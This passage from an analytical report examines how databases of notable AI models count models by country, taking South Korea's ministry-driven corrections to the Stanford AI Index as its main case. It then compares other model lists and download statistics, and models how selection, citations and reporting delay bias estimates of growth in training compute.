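South Korea's first dispute with Stanford was about a different count, that of foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks). The AI Index 2024 listed none for South Korea, compared with 109 for the United States, 20 for China, 8 for the UK and 4 for the United Arab Emirates. ZDNet Korea reporter 장 (2026) recounts in *"韓 모델 또 누락"…'AI 3강' 노린 정부, 스탠포드 지표 정조준* that the science ministry objected through the South Korean consulate in San Francisco. The ministry named models from Naver, LG, Samsung, Konan Technology and NCSoft.

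The country had no notable model in that year's report either. Yet Epoch AI had recognised two models from the Korean company Naver, HyperCLOVA 82B and HyperCLOVA X, as very large models in 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Listed Among 'Notable AI Models'... Regains Pride but Faces Investment Decline* (2025). At least part of South Korea's absence therefore came from Stanford's choice of list rather than from incomplete searching.

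The next AI Index, published on 7 April 2025, included one Korean model, LG AI Research's Exaone 3.5. It listed 40 notable models from the United States, 15 from China, 3 from France, and one each from Canada, Israel and Saudi Arabia.

The 2026 edition, published on 13 April, listed five notable models from South Korea. The ministry announced that the country had climbed from fourth place to third (*Korea ranks 3rd globally in key AI models*, The Korea Times, 2026). South Korea had previously tied for fourth with three other countries, each with one model.

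Ten days later, the ministry said that the report had omitted Korean models and that Stanford HAI would raise the total from five to eight. Both the ministry and ZDNet Korea had asked Stanford HAI to check. DigitalToday (2026) listed the eight models: four from LG AI Research and one each from Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom and NC AI. A ZDNet Korea headline from the same day named only LG and Naver as developers of the original five, so the missing models were those from Upstage, SK Telecom and NC AI.

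All three appear to have come from the government's project to build Korean foundation models, which produced five of the eight models, so the ministry had a direct interest in the correction. The omission looks worse when counted by company, because the first list included only two of the five developers.

### The corrected totals

The totals for the United States and China rose along with South Korea's. The web version of Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* now gives 59 notable models for the United States and 35 for China. ZDNet Korea reported the same totals on 11 August 2026, with 8 for South Korea.

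| Models released in 2025 | United States | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| First published total | 50 | 30 | 5 |
| Corrected total | 59 | 35 | 8 |
| Increase | 18% | 17% | 60% |
| First total as a share of the corrected one | 85% | 86% | 63% |

The sentence on Stanford HAI's web page differs from the one in the April chapter only in the two totals, so it does not explain the change. Stanford HAI told ZDNet Korea by email how it had selected the Korean models. The simplest explanation for the other increases is that Stanford HAI replaced its February copy of Epoch AI's data with a newer one.

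The first count missed a larger share of Korean models than of American or Chinese ones, but eight models are too few to establish a bias. Suppose Epoch AI misses 15% of notable models everywhere, which is the rate for the United States and China combined. The chance that it would miss at least three out of eight is

1 − 0.275 − 0.385 − 0.236 ≈ 0.10

where the three subtracted terms are the chances of missing none, one and two. A result this bad would happen about one time in ten without any bias against South Korea. The calculation also assumes that each omission is independent, but a search that overlooked the government project could miss all three models at once.

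Late additions make it risky to compare one edition of the AI Index with the next. The first published totals for 2024 and 2025 rose from 40 to 50 for the United States and from 15 to 30 for China, yet Stanford HAI reports that releases fell in every major area in 2025. Both can be true only if the 2024 totals had grown since the previous edition, to at least 51 for the United States and at least 31 for China.

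The AI Index of April 2025 therefore included at most 78% of the American models on the list ten months later, and less than half of the Chinese ones. Some of the difference may come from changes to the notability tests, but the difference is larger than any in the Korean case. For models released in 2025, the American and Chinese totals have so far risen by about the same proportion. Epoch AI may now be finding Chinese models sooner, but it has also had less time to find models it missed.

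### From corrections to a permanent office

After April, the ministry decided to send information to foreign evaluators before they published their reports. On 30 June 2026, it opened an AI policy centre with the National Information Society Agency, a government body. The centre will study law and policy, keep records of Korean models, and give those records to organisations such as Stanford HAI. Lee Yong-jin, who runs the agency's AI policy office, told 장 that global indices sometimes overlook the country's work because they don't have accurate data.

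The centre could save Epoch AI a lot of searching by keeping a national record of models. South Korea's models come from telephone companies, game studios, internet firms and start-ups, which release them in different ways. Some publish more technical detail or benchmark results than others, so a researcher abroad has trouble compiling a full list from public documents.

The four project models whose listing the ministry announced in August came from LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and Motif. With the five in the corrected count for 2025, all nine project models had been listed. The ministry noted that only the United States, China and South Korea had produced notable models so far in 2026, and presented this as evidence that Korean AI was globally competitive.

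Sha Sajadieh, who leads the AI Index, was more cautious in a September interview with 김 (2026), *스탠퍼드 AI인덱스 총괄 "한국, AI 3강 가려면 특화모델 더 내놔야"*. She considered South Korea one of the leading countries in AI overall but said its Korean-language models had not yet reached the top of the global benchmarks the Index follows. She also pointed out that the Index does not rank countries overall and a country's position depends on the measure. If she is right about the benchmarks, most of these models probably did not qualify on performance, and a place on the list is weak evidence that they lead the world.

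### What government submissions do to the measure

Adding a model that meets the rules makes the database more complete, whoever reports it. But a fair comparison between countries also requires their lists to be equally complete. Suppose two countries each have ten notable models, and the first count finds six from each. If country A's ministry then submits the missing four and nobody does the same for country B, the database will list ten models from A and six from B.

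| | True number | First count | After A's submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Country B | 10 | 6 | 6 |

The number of missing models falls from eight to four, but the first count correctly showed a tie, while the second puts A well ahead. The correction makes the database more useful for looking up a particular model but less accurate for comparing the two countries.

American companies have arguably had the advantage of more attention for years. Four of the five developers whose blogs Epoch AI read for its 2024 search were American, so a ministry that sends in Korean models may only be making up for this imbalance. That is a good defence of South Korea's correction, but the correction doesn't help smaller countries whose governments don't follow the AI Index. They may lose ground to South Korea as well as to the United States.

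A government can also raise its total by paying for training. If the cost test required $5 million per model, a state could get eight notable models, as many as South Korea had in 2025, by spending $40 million on chips and electricity, even if nobody used the models. There is no evidence that South Korea designed its project to raise its total.

Epoch AI could limit the effect of government submissions by recording who proposed each model. Analysts could then remove those submissions and see whether the ranking of countries changed. When a ministry sent in a list, staff could also spend similar effort searching for models from comparable countries.

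### Does the bias towards English matter?

Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their list favoured systems described in English, but didn't expect this to be a large problem. They argued that the vast majority of published research is in English, and that the same was almost certainly true of notable machine-learning models.

Their own references partly support the argument. They include English papers on AraGPT2, an Arabic language model, and on the Chinese models PanGu-α, CPM and Yuan 1.0, so developers who work in other languages often do publish in English. But these are the papers an English-language search would find, so the references can't show how many systems it missed.

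The argument also assumes that notable models come with research papers, which is less true now than in 2022. About a third of the large models that Rahman and colleagues listed in 2024 had no academic publication, and their Baidu searches found many Chinese models that were new to them. This shows that a company could train one of the world's largest models without enough English coverage for people who tracked such models professionally to notice it. It doesn't directly refute the 2022 claim, because large models aren't always notable.

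South Korea is a more direct test, because the missing models were notable. Language was probably only part of the cause, since inconsistent documentation would make them hard to find in any language. Translation also confuses model names. In English-language reports of the correction, DigitalToday called NC AI's model VARCO, while The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026) called it BAEKI, which sounds like the name used in the Korean press. VARCO is an older NCSoft model that the ministry had mentioned in its 2024 complaint, so someone checking DigitalToday's list against a database could conclude that the new model was already there.

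The 2022 claim was reasonable for a list drawn mainly from academic papers, but it doesn't hold for a database that also covers company announcements, particularly in the first months after a model's release. The Chinese total for 2024 at least doubled between two editions of the AI Index, so anyone who used the first figure would have put China much further behind the United States.

### Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Indian developers

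MUFG's regional figures give a rough idea of coverage elsewhere. They count the models that Epoch AI has recorded, although the bank describes them as models released.

| Region | Models | Share of the regional total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,618 | 44% |
| China | 849 | 23% |
| Europe and Central Asia | 666 | 18% |
| Rest of East Asia and the Pacific | 330 | 9% |
| North America outside the United States | 125 | 3% |
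| Middle East and North Africa | 74 | 2% |
| South Asia | 21 | 0.6% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2 | 0.05% |

Chinese developers are now well represented, but a few companies dominate. In the first count for 2025, Alibaba had 11 notable models, more than a third of China's total, and Baidu had one. Openness probably helps Chinese models get counted, because outsiders can study a downloadable model even if the company has written little about it in English. A model that runs only inside a domestic app is much harder to assess. In 2024, 12 of the 38 large models that anyone could download were Chinese, and all 12 were trained on both Chinese and English text.

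Japan is in the group of 330 with South Korea, Australia and others, so the figure gives little information about Japanese developers. According to the ministry, no Japanese model released in 2026 had become notable by 11 August. The same was true of France, the UK and Canada, which each had one notable model in the first count for 2025. Language can't be the main explanation for the gap, because the UK and Canada are largely English-speaking.

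The figure for the Middle East and North Africa combines Arabic-speaking countries with Israel and Iran. Epoch AI has found models from Arabic-speaking countries, including one notable model from Saudi Arabia in 2024 and Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Falcon-180B had used more training compute than any other downloadable model when Rahman and colleagues published their list. These are large, well-funded projects, so they are weak evidence of whether Epoch AI finds smaller Arabic models.

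India is the most puzzling case. All of South Asia has only 21 models, although Indian researchers and technology companies routinely publish in English. Either the region has trained few models that meet Epoch AI's entry requirements, or Epoch AI has not looked in the right places. Researchers could help settle the question by independently listing well-documented models from Indian universities, companies and government programmes, then calculating what share of them the database already contains. The ministry's request provided a similar check for South Korea, where the first count included five of the eight notable models.

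## Databases that select by other rules

Several lists of AI models could serve as an outside check on Epoch AI's, because they select models for reasons other than citations, cost or record results. *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues) traces how models depend on datasets and how applications depend on models. Thompson (2026) documents language models by hand. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks downloads of prominent open-weight language models, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) tracks downloads of almost half of all the models on Hugging Face.

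| List | What it admits | Size | Maintainer | Latest sign of upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecosystem Graphs | Foundation models, with related datasets and applications | 262 entries in March 2023 | Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) | October 2024 |
| Models Table | Language models of any size, released or not | Over 800 in June 2026 | Alan D. Thompson | June 2026 |
| Interconnects' tracked models | Prominent open-weight language models since ChatGPT | About 1,500 in spring 2026 | Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand | August 2026 |
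| Economies of Open Intelligence | Hugging Face models with at least 200 downloads | 851,000 in August 2025 | Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face | Public dashboard with figures for 2025 |

### Links between models and products

Ecosystem Graphs records technical dependencies, such as Bing's on GPT-4, and dependencies between organisations, such as Microsoft's on OpenAI. The first version of the paper, *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023), covered 64 datasets, 128 models and 70 applications from 63 organisations, with 356 dependencies between them. Just over half of the entries were datasets or applications, which a database of models alone would leave out.

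The project's launch announcement, Stanford CRFM's *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023), gives an example of how the links can be used. If OpenAI's API (the service through which other companies use its models) went down, someone could follow the links to find the products that would stop working. The links would also show which models were trained on a faulty dataset. Epoch AI records the base model of a fine-tuned model, but not the products built on it.

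This wider scope takes more work to maintain, since each new product may need several links and companies often don't disclose whose model they use. It is unclear whether anyone still updates the graph. Code Maven's *stanford-crfm*, a listing of the center's software projects, dates the last change to the graph to 10 October 2024. But Code Maven probably compiled the listing that month, since its latest date for HELM, the center's leaderboard, is only six days later. The listing therefore can't show whether updates stopped. Stanford CRFM still called the graph an ongoing effort on a copy of its project page from December 2025, though such descriptions often stay online after the work has ended.

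### One person's table of language models

Thompson's *Models Table* lists both Cambridge's MACE-MP-0, with about 4.7 million parameters, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which he puts at 10 trillion. It includes hobby projects, and a colour code separates models that people can use from those shown only in a demonstration and those never released outside the laboratory. Download rankings can't cover that last group. Thompson says he updates the table on the day each model launches. He also sells a fuller version, which had over 900 models in June 2026, according to his Hugging Face page.

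Most of the parameter counts for closed models are Thompson's own estimates. When he writes 2 trillion, he means somewhere between 1 trillion and 3 or 4 trillion. He bases the estimates on prices, benchmark scores, chip supplies, rumours and private conversations with laboratories. He can't disclose those conversations, so outsiders can't fully check the results. His February 2025 estimate of 3 trillion parameters for Grok-3 matched the figure xAI's chief executive gave that November.

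Thompson also compares his estimates with those of Pine AI, which infers a model's size from how many facts it can recall. He highlights four models on which the two roughly agree, but they disagree on others in his table. He lists OpenAI's o1 at 200 billion parameters, while Pine AI estimates about 3.5 trillion, with a 90% range of 1.2 to 10.3 trillion. Thompson argues that Pine AI measures stored knowledge, which can exceed what a parameter count would suggest. That may explain part of the gap, but a factor of 17 is too large to rely on such figures when measuring growth.

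The table also has a rating that is training compute in disguise. With parameters and tokens both in billions, the formula is

score = √(parameters × tokens) / 300

Llama 2-70B scores √(70 × 2,000) / 300 ≈ 1.2. Thompson considered any model with a score of at least 1 powerful in mid-2023. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, a score of 1 corresponds to 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about five times Epoch AI's large-scale threshold. This conversion doesn't work for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion at a time, so a compute estimate based on its total parameters would be about 33 times too high.

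### The models that Interconnects tracks

Lambert and Brand, who write the newsletter Interconnects, include "prominent" models that take in text and produce text. They leave out image generators and embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search. They set no numerical threshold for prominence, so inclusion depends on their judgement, but they publish the list and anyone can check it for omissions.

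The list is growing quickly. Interconnects' earlier post *8 plots that explain the state of open models* put it at 1,152 models. By August 2026, Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard* described a core of a few thousand, from which the staff had picked 792 for closer attention. The download dashboard updates daily.

Excluding embedding models has a large effect. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's mid-year report, gives 1.55 billion downloads in seven months for a single small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Lambert and Brand count 1.15 billion downloads over more than two years for all the Chinese language models they track.

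A minimum size would be easier to apply than a test of prominence. In *Foundation Model Tracker*, Liao (2022) set out to follow nearly every model above 1 billion parameters. That rule would exclude Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, which people and programs had downloaded 108 million times by May 2026.

### Why China leads in downloads and the United States in notable models

The United States had 59 notable models to China's 35 in the corrected count for 2025, but China leads in most recent counts of downloads. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the past year. daily.dev's summary of that report, *China is winning the open source AI race*, gives the American share as 36.5%. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reproduces a wider gap from the project run by Longpre and colleagues.

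| Source | Downloads counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand | Tracked language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 1.15 billion (56%) | 723 million (35%) |
| Hugging Face and daily.dev | All models, February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| The Decoder | Models less than a year old, 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Longpre and colleagues | Models created August 2024 to August 2025, one download per user per day | 17.1% | 15.8% |
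| Longpre and colleagues | Models less than a year old, June 2020 to August 2025, one download per user per day | 6.3% | 27.5% |

The last two rows come from the same study, and the choice of period alone reverses the order. Longpre and colleagues count one download per user per day because software tests may fetch the same model repeatedly. Their all-time figures also ignore downloads of models more than a year old, many of which come from outdated programs that are still running. The Decoder's figures probably come from the project's public dashboard, which lacks the data needed to remove repeat downloads. That could explain some of China's larger lead in The Decoder's figures, although the periods differ too.

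Neither country has a majority in the narrower counts, because unaffiliated users and international groups uploaded models that received 58% of the downloads in the fourth row. Many of these uploaders repackage other developers' models, and crediting the copies to the original developers would change the national shares again. Lambert and Brand avoid most of this problem by assigning each developer to the United States, China or Europe by its headquarters. Their list of assignments has no South Korean company, so South Korea, which came third in notable models, is missing from their regional comparison.

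China can lead in downloads while the United States leads in notable models because a closed model can count as notable but has no files to download. The leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed, while most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission on China.

Download counts also tend to be higher for small models, which run on cheap hardware and are used in automated tests. Six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters drew 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all the models of six other developers combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia. The six Qwen3 models could add at most six to a count of notable models.

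Much of China's lead comes from Alibaba, whose Qwen family accounts for 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads in Lambert and Brand's data. Without Qwen, China would have about 208 million, less than a third of the American total. Leaving out Meta's Llama family as well would cut the American total to 247 million, close to China's.

Lambert and Brand propose a measure that compares models of similar size and age:

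relative adoption = model's downloads after t days / downloads of the 10th-ranked model in its size class after t days

Qwen3.5-4B had 166,000 downloads after a week, compared with about 24,000 for the tenth-ranked model in its class, so it scored 7. OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS 120B scored 19 after a week, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1 throughout. Some American models therefore look strong on this measure even though Chinese models lead in total downloads.

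None of these figures measures how much people use a model, because a company can download one copy and serve millions of customers with it. Lambert and Brand also look at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, where the Chinese share of open-model use rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use OpenRouter because its users and selection of models are limited, and its figures overrepresent models that are hard to reach elsewhere. The trend is probably real, but the exact share is weak evidence of use outside that service.

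Counting derivatives, the models that people make from an existing one, gives better evidence of what developers build with than counting notable models does. *국내 AI 파생 모델 절반이 중국산…알리바바 '큐원'에 편중* (이, 2026) reports a study of 1,845 language models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Developers built 49.3% of them on Chinese models, up from 1.2% in 2023, 35.9% on American models and 14.9% on Korean ones. Alibaba's Qwen was the basis for 864 of the models and the more famous DeepSeek for only 19, a reliance on Alibaba that South Korea's place in the notable count does not show.

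### Estimating what two lists both miss

The overlap between two independent lists can show roughly how many models are on neither, by the same reasoning as for two searches. If the first list has n1 models, the second has n2 and m are on both, the total is

N ≈ n1 × n2 / m

Suppose 1,000 models exist. List A has 400 of them and list B has 300. If the compilers worked independently, A should contain about 40% of B's models, or 120, and the formula gives the right total. Now suppose A's compilers read list B and copy 100 models they had missed.

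| | List A | List B | On both | Estimated total | Different models listed | Estimated missing from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent lists | 400 | 300 | 120 | 1,000 | 580 | 420 |
| After A copies 100 models from B | 500 | 300 | 220 | 682 | 580 | 102 |

The true number missing is still 420, but the estimate has fallen by three quarters. If A's staff copied every model on list B, the estimate would be zero.

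Owen and Rahman, who wrote Epoch AI's documentation, credit Ecosystem Graphs, Thompson's table and Hugging Face among the sources where they found models. They don't identify which models came from which source, so an analyst can't use the credits to remove the copied entries. Since February 2024, Epoch AI has also used Ecosystem Graphs to label which of its own entries are foundation models. Two of the other lists are also connected, because Liao, who started the Foundation Model Tracker, co-authored Ecosystem Graphs.

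Publicity would create too much overlap even if nobody copied anything, as it does with searches. Different admission rules can create too little. Interconnects tracks only open-weight models, so a list of closed models would have no overlap with it and the formula would divide by zero. Restricting both lists to open language models released since ChatGPT would solve that problem, but not the copying or the publicity. A more reliable estimate would need a second list compiled without consulting Epoch AI or its sources, such as universities' internal records of the models their staff had trained.

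## How survivorship, citations and reporting delay bias the record

A database can miss most of the world's models and still give the right growth rate for compute. Suppose its models use, on average, ten times as much compute as other models from the same year. The fitted line is then one order of magnitude too high, but its slope is wrong only if that gap widens or narrows over time.

This gap is the selection effect: the average log10 compute of the models included from a given year, minus the average for all models from that year. It leads to a simple formula:

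measured slope = true slope + yearly change in the selection effect

### A constructed example

Suppose the log10 compute of each year's models follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the mean rises by 0.6 a year, or 4x growth. In year 0, a database includes only the half of all models with the most compute. These models average 0.80 standard deviations above the mean for all models, so selection raises the database's average log10 compute by 0.80 × 1.5 = 1.20. By year 10, the database includes only the top tenth, which averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so selection raises the average by 2.63.

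yearly change = (2.63 − 1.20) / 10 ≈ 0.14

measured slope = 0.60 + 0.14 = 0.74

An analyst would report growth of 5.5x a year instead of 4x. The table compares this result with the results of other rules applied to the same models. The last row assumes that the average model uses 10^20 FLOP in year 0.

| Included in year 0 | Included in year 10 | Selection effect, year 0 | Selection effect, year 10 | Measured growth |
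|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | Top half | 1.20 | 1.20 | 4.0x |
| Top tenth | Top tenth | 2.63 | 2.63 | 4.0x |
| Top half | Top tenth | 1.20 | 2.63 | 5.5x |
| Top tenth | Top half | 2.63 | 1.20 | 2.9x |
| All above 10^23 FLOP (2% of models) | All above 10^23 FLOP (98% of models) | 3.56 | 0.08 | 1.8x |

The fixed threshold gives the worst result. In year 0 only exceptional models pass it, but by year 10 almost every model does, so a list of large-scale models is a poor basis for estimating a growth rate.

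The timing of a change also matters. If true growth is constant but the share of models included falls from 50% to 10% by four percentage points a year, measured growth is 5.1x in the first five years and 6.0x in the next five, so growth appears to accelerate.

Epoch AI's notability tests don't rank models by compute directly, which weakens the selection effect. If staff chose models by importance, and importance had a correlation of 0.5 with log compute, the effect would be half as large and measured growth in the main example would be 4.7x.

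Sevilla and colleagues used one filter that excluded models whose log compute was more than two standard deviations below the average for models published within a year and a half of them. This removed five of their 123 systems, mostly from new areas such as poker and the card game Hanabi. Because the cut-off is relative to models from the same period, it should stay about equally strict over time and affect the height of the trend line more than its slope.

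### Models from before 2010

Epoch AI's database has 215 models from before 2010, fewer than four a year over six decades, compared with about 200 a year since. Most of the difference reflects the growth of the field, but some is survivorship bias, because the textbooks and reviews that cover the early period leave out most ordinary models.

It isn't clear whether the remembered models used more compute than the forgotten ones. Some were ambitious projects on the best machines available, while others became famous for an idea tested on a very small network. If the remembered models were larger than average, and selection loosened as archives improved, the record understates growth in compute before 2010.

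A change in the selection effect distorts a growth trend less when the trend covers a long period. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 21.3 months from 1952 to 2010, a slope of 0.17 orders of magnitude per year, based on only 19 models. If the selection effect had fallen by an order of magnitude over those 58 years, it would have lowered the slope by 0.017, and the true doubling time would be about 19 months. The same fall over four years would lower a slope by 0.25, enough to make growth of 4x a year look like 2.2x.

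Survivorship is also too weak to explain the sharp acceleration around 2010. The slope in the 2022 study rose from 0.17 to about 0.64. For selection alone to produce that rise, its effect would have had to grow by nearly six orders of magnitude in 12 years. In the constructed example, going from including every model to including only the top 1% would increase the effect by four orders of magnitude.

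### Citations and the newest models

Recent models that can qualify only through citations are underrepresented because citations take time to accumulate. A paper that gains 500 citations a year needs two years to reach 1,000 and ten to reach 5,000. An expensive commercial model, however, can qualify on the day of its release through its training cost or a record result. Epoch AI gives this difference as one reason small models are scarce in its recent data.

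Suppose 100 models from one year will eventually count as notable. Forty of them qualify at once and have an average log10 compute of 24. The other 60 qualify later through citations and average 22.

average at first = 24.0

average in the end = (40 × 24 + 60 × 22) / 100 = 22.8

The average for that year falls by 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16, even though nobody has revised an estimate. A line fitted before the citations accumulate will overstate the growth rate.

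Epoch AI's higher citation threshold makes this worse. For papers that gain 500 citations a year, the old threshold left out cheap models from the latest two years, while the new one leaves out those from the latest ten, which is most of the period since deep learning became popular. If Epoch AI has applied the new threshold to old entries, its record now resembles the main example, in which selection becomes steadily stricter towards the present.

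In contrast, the growth of the field makes a fixed number of citations easier to reach, because more researchers now write papers that could cite a given model. This probably matters less for models from the last few years, since even a popular paper needs time to collect citations.

### Record results, failed runs and small models

More compute often improves performance, so models that set records tend to use a lot of it. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding that compute explains 71% of the variation in performance on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, which implies a correlation of about 0.84 (the square root of 0.71). If a database selected models by ImageNet performance and tightened its selection as in the main example, measured growth would be 5.3x. The correlation could be lower among models from a single year, since comparisons across years also reflect improvements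 in method.

A test for record results can become stricter without any change to the rule. Suppose ten models compete on a benchmark in year 0 and 100 in year 10, and the one with the most compute always wins. The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 100 averages 2.51. With the spread used earlier, the winners' compute would grow by 5.6x a year while the typical model's grew by 4x. New benchmarks reduce this effect by creating more winners.

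Failed and abandoned runs are almost entirely missing from the record. For successful models, the recorded compute covers only the final training run, not the trials before it. Besiroglu and colleagues note that this would not bias their estimates if the final run were a constant fraction of the total, but they don't know whether larger projects spend proportionally more on trials. The effect on growth estimates is probably small. If recorded compute grew by 4x a year while the final run's share of a project's compute fell from 50% to 25% over ten years, total compute would grow by 4.3x a year.

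Whole projects that fail are harder to correct for, because companies may never announce them. If failures become more common as runs grow, the recorded models will account for a smaller share of what companies spend.

Besiroglu and colleagues also suspect that researchers are more likely to report compute details when they have used a lot of it. Leading machine-learning conferences now require or encourage authors to describe their hardware. If that has led more researchers to report compute for small training runs, the bias toward high-compute models has weakened over time and measured growth in compute is too low. Companies' growing secrecy about their largest models also lowers measured growth, because it removes models from the top of the range.

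Small models are the most likely to fail the notability tests, so *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* treats trends among these models as less reliable.

### Delay or decline after 2021

The number of notable models with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021, which could reflect a reporting lag, a real decline, or both. Reporting can lag because models take time to gain citations and users, and because, as Epoch AI notes, details about a model sometimes emerge long after its publication.

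Older copies of the database help show whether the decline is real or caused by reporting delay. A real decline would begin in the same year in every copy, while one caused by delay would begin later in each new copy as staff filled in the earlier years. Epoch AI checked a year-old copy and found that the decline began earlier there, so delay must explain at least part of it, although there could also be a real decline.

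Data from late 2026 would give a stronger test, because models from 2022 have had four years to attract citations and attention. If the count for 2022 is still below that for 2021, reporting lag is a less convincing explanation. Both copies of the database would need the same citation threshold, because raising it from 1,000 to 5,000 citations could itself lower the count.

Forecasts depend heavily on how the recent fall is explained. Epoch AI's median forecast of 162 new models in 2030 includes the fall in its trend. Its aggressive scenario assumes that the whole fall is due to reporting delay, so it extends the 25% growth seen from 2010 to 2021, which gives 310 models.

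Another delay arises because Epoch AI dates a model by its publication, announcement or release, which may be months after its training ended. A constant delay shifts the trend line later without changing its slope, but a shrinking delay makes growth look faster. If companies cut the delay from 12 months to six over ten years of training, those ten years of growth would appear in nine and a half years of release dates. Growth of 4x a year would then look like 4.3x.

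### What the 2022 study expected

In an appendix on limitations, Sevilla and colleagues considered how a list of perhaps 1,000 models would have changed their results. They expected it to contain more papers with few citations, which tend to describe cheaper experiments.

| Change to the list | Expected effect on doubling time |
|---|---|
| More little-cited papers, spread evenly over each era | None, though the line would be lower |
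| More little-cited papers, mainly from the later part of the era before deep learning | Slightly longer in that era |
| More small experiments in recent eras | Shorter in those eras |
| A higher proportion of models that seem notable | Longer |

The expectations in the top two rows follow from the slope formula. Adding low-compute models evenly across the years lowers each year's average by about the same amount, while adding them mainly towards the end of a period flattens the line.

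The other two rows depend on a finding from the study. Sevilla and colleagues divided recent systems into large-scale models, which began with AlphaGo in late 2015, and regular-scale models. From 2016 to 2022, compute doubled every 10.7 months for the large-scale models and every 5.9 months for the regular-scale ones. The doubling time calculated from a list should therefore rise with its share of large-scale models.

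That reasoning works if both groups cover the whole period, but the large-scale models appeared only in its second half. They also used far more compute than the others, so including them raises the end of the line and makes it steeper, which counters the other effect.

Suppose regular models grow by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year from 2010 to 2021. Suppose also that one large model appears each year from 2016, and that these large models start 2.5 orders of magnitude above the regular ones and grow by 0.35 orders of magnitude a year.

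| Regular models per year | Doubling time, 2016–2021 | Doubling time, 2010–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 months | 5.2 months |
| 4 | 6.6 months | 5.6 months |

Adding small models shortens the doubling time in the recent period, as Sevilla and colleagues expected, but lengthens it over the full period. Their real data partly match this pattern. Leaving out the large-scale models shortened the doubling time from 6.7 to 5.9 months for 2016 to 2022, but left it at 5.6 months for 2010 to 2022.

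The claim that favouring notable models lengthens doubling times is plausible for a short recent period but doubtful for the whole deep learning era. Sevilla and colleagues describe notable models as likely to be "large and recent", and adding such models to data covering a long period should normally shorten the doubling time.

Even the slower growth of large-scale models is uncertain. The estimate is based on 19 systems, and the 95% range for their doubling time is 7.9 to 25.6 months. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that the slowdown might be noise. Epoch AI has since cut the recorded compute of AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which were among the earliest of the 19, by a factor of more than 100. Lower values at the start of the trend would make the estimated growth faster.

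The 2022 appendix expected a larger sample to shorten the measured doubling time of compute. By 2024, Epoch AI had compute estimates for 333 notable models since 2010, up from 98, but the measured doubling time had risen from 5.6 to 5.9 months, as growth fell from 4.4x to 4.1x a year. This is a weak test of the prediction, because the newer sample also covers two more years and the change is well within the margin of error.

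Sevilla and colleagues expected mistakes in their calculations to be significant. They had published their working so that readers could check it, but had received few corrections.

### Dropping the latest years

The simplest remedy for reporting lag is to leave out the newest data, as Kumar and Manning did with 2024, but it is hard to decide how many years to drop. Suppose a ten-year record has the same number of models each year and true growth is 4x. Suppose also that small models are still missing from the last three years, which makes the averages for those years too high by 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 orders of magnitude.

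| Latest years dropped | Measured growth | Increase in the slope's margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8x | None |
| 1 | 4.5x | 17% |
| 2 | 4.2x | 40% |
| 3 | 4.0x | 72% |

Dropping one year removes less than half of the error in the growth rate. Dropping all three years removes the error but makes the slope much less certain, because the line is fitted to fewer models over a shorter period. It also hides any recent change in growth, which is often what readers most want to know about.

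### Weighting for missing models

Weighting keeps the recent models but counts some more than once. Suppose a year had 30 large models with an average log10 compute of 24 and 30 small ones with an average of 22. The database so far includes 27 of the large models and nine of the small ones.

unweighted average = (27 × 24 + 9 × 22) / 36 = 23.5

weighted average = (30 × 24 + 30 × 22) / 60 = 23.0

The weighted result is right because each small model counts as 30/9 models and each large one as 30/27. In practice, an analyst would have to estimate what share of each group the database includes, perhaps by checking how many models from an earlier year were missing from an old copy. This assumes that delays stay the same and that models found early resemble those found late. The weights would also have to differ by country, because Stanford HAI's first count for 2024 missed a much larger share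 of Chinese models than of American ones. Weighting can't correct the count of small models for a year in which the database has none.

Kumar and Manning tried a related correction in their forecasts. In the notable data, a group of models ten times as large as another typically received about ten times as much compute in total. That means the two groups contained roughly equal numbers of models, although one would expect more of the cheaper kind. In symbols, with k for the power of ten by which total compute rises with each tenfold increase in model size,

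models in the smaller group / models in the larger group ≈ 10^(1 − k)

Historical values of k ranged from 0.9 to 1.1. At k = 0.5, the number of models would roughly triple with each tenfold decrease in size. Kumar and Manning reran their forecasts with values from 0.5 to 0.9, but they had no clear way to tell which value would correct for the missing models.

### Selecting the top N

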